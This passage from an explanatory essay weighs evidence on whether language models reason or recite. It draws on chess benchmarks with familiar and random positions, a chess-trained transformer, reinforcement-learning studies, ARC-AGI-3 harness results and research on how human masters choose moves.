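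Wu and colleagues found that models that were better at the normal version of a task were generally better at the changed version too. They did not conclude that the models only recite, writing instead that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and can coexist in different proportions.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" acknowledges that a changed task may be harder in itself, and that some of the changed conditions probably appear in training text. The chess position with knights and bishops swapped, for example, is one of the starting positions of Chess960, a variant with shuffled back rows. The models tested in the paper, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all date from early 2023, and none is a reasoning model.

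### Familiar, unfamiliar and random positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the rules and varied the positions instead. They collected 1,500 positions in three equal groups:

- Familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Near-familiar positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
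- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares.

Each model received the position in FEN and gave one move. Stockfish calculated how many centipawns the move lost, up to 1,000, and every illegal move counted as 1,000. The table shows the average loss. Four of the six GPT-5 averages and the limit of 30 percent are not in the paper but follow from its other figures.

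| Model (effort) | Familiar | Near-familiar | Random | Illegal in random positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (moderate) | 12 | 72 | 299 | at most 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (minimal) | 14 | 207 | 729 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (reasoning off) | 35 | 434 | 830 | 72 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 51 | 493 | 846 | at least 70 |

All the models did much worse as the positions became less familiar. In familiar positions, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves 0.2 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 2.2 percent. Even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only legal moves, GPT-5 on minimal effort played no better than chance in the random positions. Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per position, averaged between 4 and 54 centipawns in the three groups and never made an illegal move.

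Average centipawn loss rises partly because the positions are harder. A position full of undefended pieces offers more ways to lose one, so even a player with no memory of past games would play worse there. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence because the rules are the same in every position.

Even finding a legal move may be harder in the random positions, though. The generator ruled out check only for the side not to move. The player to move was therefore probably in check far more often than in normal openings, and a player in check may have only two or three legal moves. Formatting also inflated Claude Opus 4.6's count of illegal moves. The program could not read 14.4 percent of the model's answers and counted them as illegal, which accounts for almost half of its illegal moves. The general pattern remained when Pleiss and colleagues graded the same answers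 in a second notation.

### What written reasoning added

The two GPT-5 rows show the same model with little and with moderate reasoning. The additional reasoning cut the average loss by 77 percent in familiar positions, 85 percent in near-familiar ones and 65 percent in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memory, because the improvement per thousand tokens was 22.5 percent in familiar positions but only 3.8 percent in random ones.

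Measuring the reduction per thousand tokens is biased against hard positions. GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per random one. Because no reduction can exceed 100 percent, even perfect play in the random positions would have scored only 5.9 percent per thousand tokens. The low figure mostly shows that GPT-5 reasoned for longer about unfamiliar positions.

The same data can support nearly the opposite conclusion. In random positions, where memory should help least, reasoning lowered the average loss by almost 550 centipawns and cut the rate of illegal moves by more than half. Writing out its reasoning evidently let the model do something it could not do by answering immediately. But that reasoning was unreliable, since the model still played far worse in random positions than in familiar ones.

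Pleiss and colleagues also find that progress in unfamiliar positions is slowing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort, the average loss fell by 70 percent in familiar positions and 6 percent in random ones. But this comparison limits GPT-5's reasoning, which was what helped it most in the random positions. The researchers collected the GPT-5 answers in autumn 2025, so the results do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

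### A chess network that mostly kept to the rules

A network trained only on chess followed the rules much better in strange positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained the 270-million-parameter network on about 525 million positions, written in FEN, to predict Stockfish's best move. It has the same general architecture as a language model.

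Before training the network, the researchers removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions are legal because a pawn that reaches the far row can become another piece. The researchers then tested the network on the removed positions and on even stranger boards, without giving it a list of legal moves.

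| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 56.3 |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move mostly carried over to boards it had never seen. On a set of unusual puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a piece that was shielding its own king. The reasoning model o3 made the same kind of mistake in one of Marcus's examples, so the error is not unique to language models.

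Knowing the rules did not guarantee good moves. On the boards with many knights, the network almost always made legal moves but hardly ever found the best one. The low score for Chess960 starting positions is less informative, because several first moves are usually about equally good.

Full games show the same division. The network's Lichess rating was 1571 at Chess960 and 1550 at standard chess. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it fell from third of six in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way in both games, while people lose the help of memorised openings. The human players on Lichess would then have become weaker along with the network.

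In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The network still made legal moves 96 percent of the time, but it came last against the engines and had a Lichess rating of only 1178. It could apply the rules for moving pieces but could only partly adapt its strategy to a new goal.

These results are evidence that this type of network can learn general rules. They do not show that general-purpose language models have learned them, because those models are unlikely to be trained on half a billion labelled chess positions. The network also chooses each move without writing out any reasoning, so its ability to follow the rules is not evidence that it looks ahead.

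### Training language models to play better

If language models play a game badly because they have had little training on it, more training should help. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on 19,200 chess positions from Lichess puzzles. The prompt gave the position and the legal moves, and the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing a move.

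Hwang and colleagues tried two kinds of reward. One gave a point only for the correct move. The other used the winning chances estimated by DeepMind's chess network, so a decent move earned more than a terrible one. Graded rewards generally worked better, as they did in ChessArena.

Even with graded rewards, the models stopped improving once they solved 25 to 30 percent of puzzles, while chess networks rated about 1800 solve 66.5 percent. Hwang and colleagues then gave two of the models 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning before the reinforcement learning. The models' analyses became more thorough, but neither model solved more puzzles, and Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer than before.

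Two further tests suggest why the models played poorly. In the first, the original models were given a position and one to five moves and had to write the resulting position in FEN. None ever got it right. One wrong character presumably spoils an answer, so the score of 0 does not show how much of the board they got wrong. In the second, they had to pick the better of two moves. The versions trained to follow instructions scored between 52 and 54 percent, about the same as guessing.

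Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models had too little chess knowledge for reinforcement learning to build on. This fits the results of ChessArena, where Qwen3-8B improved greatly through reinforcement learning after training on chess texts and thousands of worked examples. Longer reasoning does not help much if the model gets the board position wrong at every step.

Hwang and colleagues measured only chess, so their study cannot show whether learning a game improves other reasoning. ChessArena tested this and found that, after chess training, Qwen3-8B improved clearly on only one of six other benchmarks. This is weak evidence that chess can teach a general skill. The model may still be reasoning when it plays chess, because a person can also become very good at calculating chess moves without getting better at anything else.

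### ARC-AGI-3: new games with no instructions

Newly invented games reduce the advantage of practice. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of abstract turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. Frontier models scored under 1 percent at launch, which Pleiss and colleagues cite as a sign of persistent limits in reasoning.

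Six months later, that result was out of date. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent on an adapted one. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent on the standard harness in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100 percent with the adapted one.

With the standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores in percent.

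| Effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Preserving the model's earlier work affected its score far more than the effort setting did. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, stresses this difference and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The title overstates the harness's role, because ARC Prize describes the adapted harness as preserving the model's own work, not as supplying rules or solutions. The standard score is still fairer for comparing companies, since every model gets the same interface.

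Many chess harnesses also discard a model's earlier reasoning. LLM Chess, for example, starts a new conversation at every move. This probably matters less in chess than in ARC-AGI-3, because a FEN line contains nearly everything a player needs to choose a move. In ARC-AGI-3, a model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to rediscover the rules.

GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. On maximum effort with the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. Its notes were compact records of the game, such as `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which gives the turn, the player's position, whether it is carrying anything and the direction it faces.

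### Marcus on GPT-6 Astra

These notes are close to what Marcus had said language models lack. They list the objects in a small world, and the model updates them as the game changes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus calls the model impressive and says it is "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds symbolic world models, an approach he had long recommended.

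The result supports Marcus's view that explicit records of the world help a system to plan. But it contradicts his earlier claim that language models never form them, unless OpenAI has added a separate component. Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how the system works. At least with the standard harness, the model wrote its records as ordinary text, without running any code.

Marcus says the key question now is how robust this ability is. He expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks and better results where a program can check the answer. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that the model has general human-level intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

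ARC-AGI-3 is also limited as a test of strategic reasoning, because it mainly tests whether a player can discover rules and plan with them. A chess player has to allow for an opponent who looks for the most damaging reply. One ARC-AGI-3 game has guards and moving patrols, but they follow fixed rules, so a player can learn to predict them. A high score is therefore strong evidence of planning in unfamiliar settings but much weaker evidence of reasoning about an opponent.

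### New mathematics and amateur chess

GPT-6 Astra's weak chess is even more surprising given its results in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and says that the model has helped to solve long-standing open problems. On ChessBenchLLM, the model is rated 1996 at high effort, well below master level.

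Part of the contrast comes from who the model is compared with. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did better than typical members of the public who had never seen the games. It is also good at chess by that standard, since the median rating on Lichess is about 1500. It looks weak only when compared with masters, who have practised for years.

Still, the gap between its mathematics and its chess counts against the first premise of the argument. If one general ability determined performance in every field, a model that helps to solve open problems should not lose to strong amateurs at chess. The most likely explanation is a difference in training. Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check many of the answers. They could do the same with chess, but xAI, for one, said it had made almost no effort to. When researchers trained models for chess, as with Queen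 and Qwen3-8B-Chess, models with only a few billion parameters improved by hundreds of rating points.

People need separate practice in each field. Someone with mathematical talent still has to practise chess to master it, and mastering chess brings no special ability to prove theorems. A sceptic could argue that a truly general reasoner would not need separate practice in every field, but people also fail to meet that standard.

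A more modest form of the sceptic's argument still holds. An intelligent adult who has learned the rules and has plenty of time should rarely make an illegal move, even in a strange position. GPT-5 often made illegal moves in the random positions, at least at minimal effort. It is unknown whether the leading models of late 2026 still do, but repeating the test could show this.

### How strong human players choose their moves

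Contrasting reasoning with pattern matching assumes that a player does one or the other. Psychologists have studied how human chess players choose moves since the 1930s, when Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, began asking players to think aloud. Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker experts but did not look much further ahead or consider many more moves. They seemed to notice the right moves to consider sooner.

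In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. With middlegame positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. With pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces rather than individual pieces. They tested only three people, and later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even with random positions.

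Pleiss and colleagues ran a similar test with random positions, and the models they tested also did much worse on them. Masters, too, remember such positions less well, but nobody concludes from this that masters cannot reason. A model that plays worse in unfamiliar positions may therefore be using both recognition and reasoning. However, recalling a position is a different task from choosing a move, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test any people, so we don't know how much worse human players would do on their positions.

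Human players also gain from thinking a move through. They come up with a move by recognition, then check it by looking ahead. In a 2012 study, Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson and colleagues compared the first move that players mentioned with the one they chose after thinking aloud. Both the experts and the weaker tournament players usually improved on their first idea.

The back-rank mate from the discussion of Epoch AI's puzzles shows why the check matters. White gave up the queen on e8 and mated with the rook, because Black's own pawns blocked the king's escape. Here is the same position with one black pawn a square further forward:

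`3r2k1/5pp1/7p/q7/8/8/4QPPP/4R1K1 w - - 0 30`

The pattern looks almost the same, but the king can now escape to h7, so `e2e8` loses a queen for a rook. A player who relies on recognition alone is likely to play the sacrifice in both positions, while one who also looks three plies ahead will play it only in the first.

Pairs like this would test lookahead more directly than a rating does, because the two positions are about equally familiar and differ mainly in what follows from the move. Pleiss and colleagues suggest three related improvements to their own test. Giving models the full list of legal moves would separate choosing a move from knowing the rules. Matching rare positions to common ones by material and number of legal moves would separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. They also suggest testing people on the random positions.
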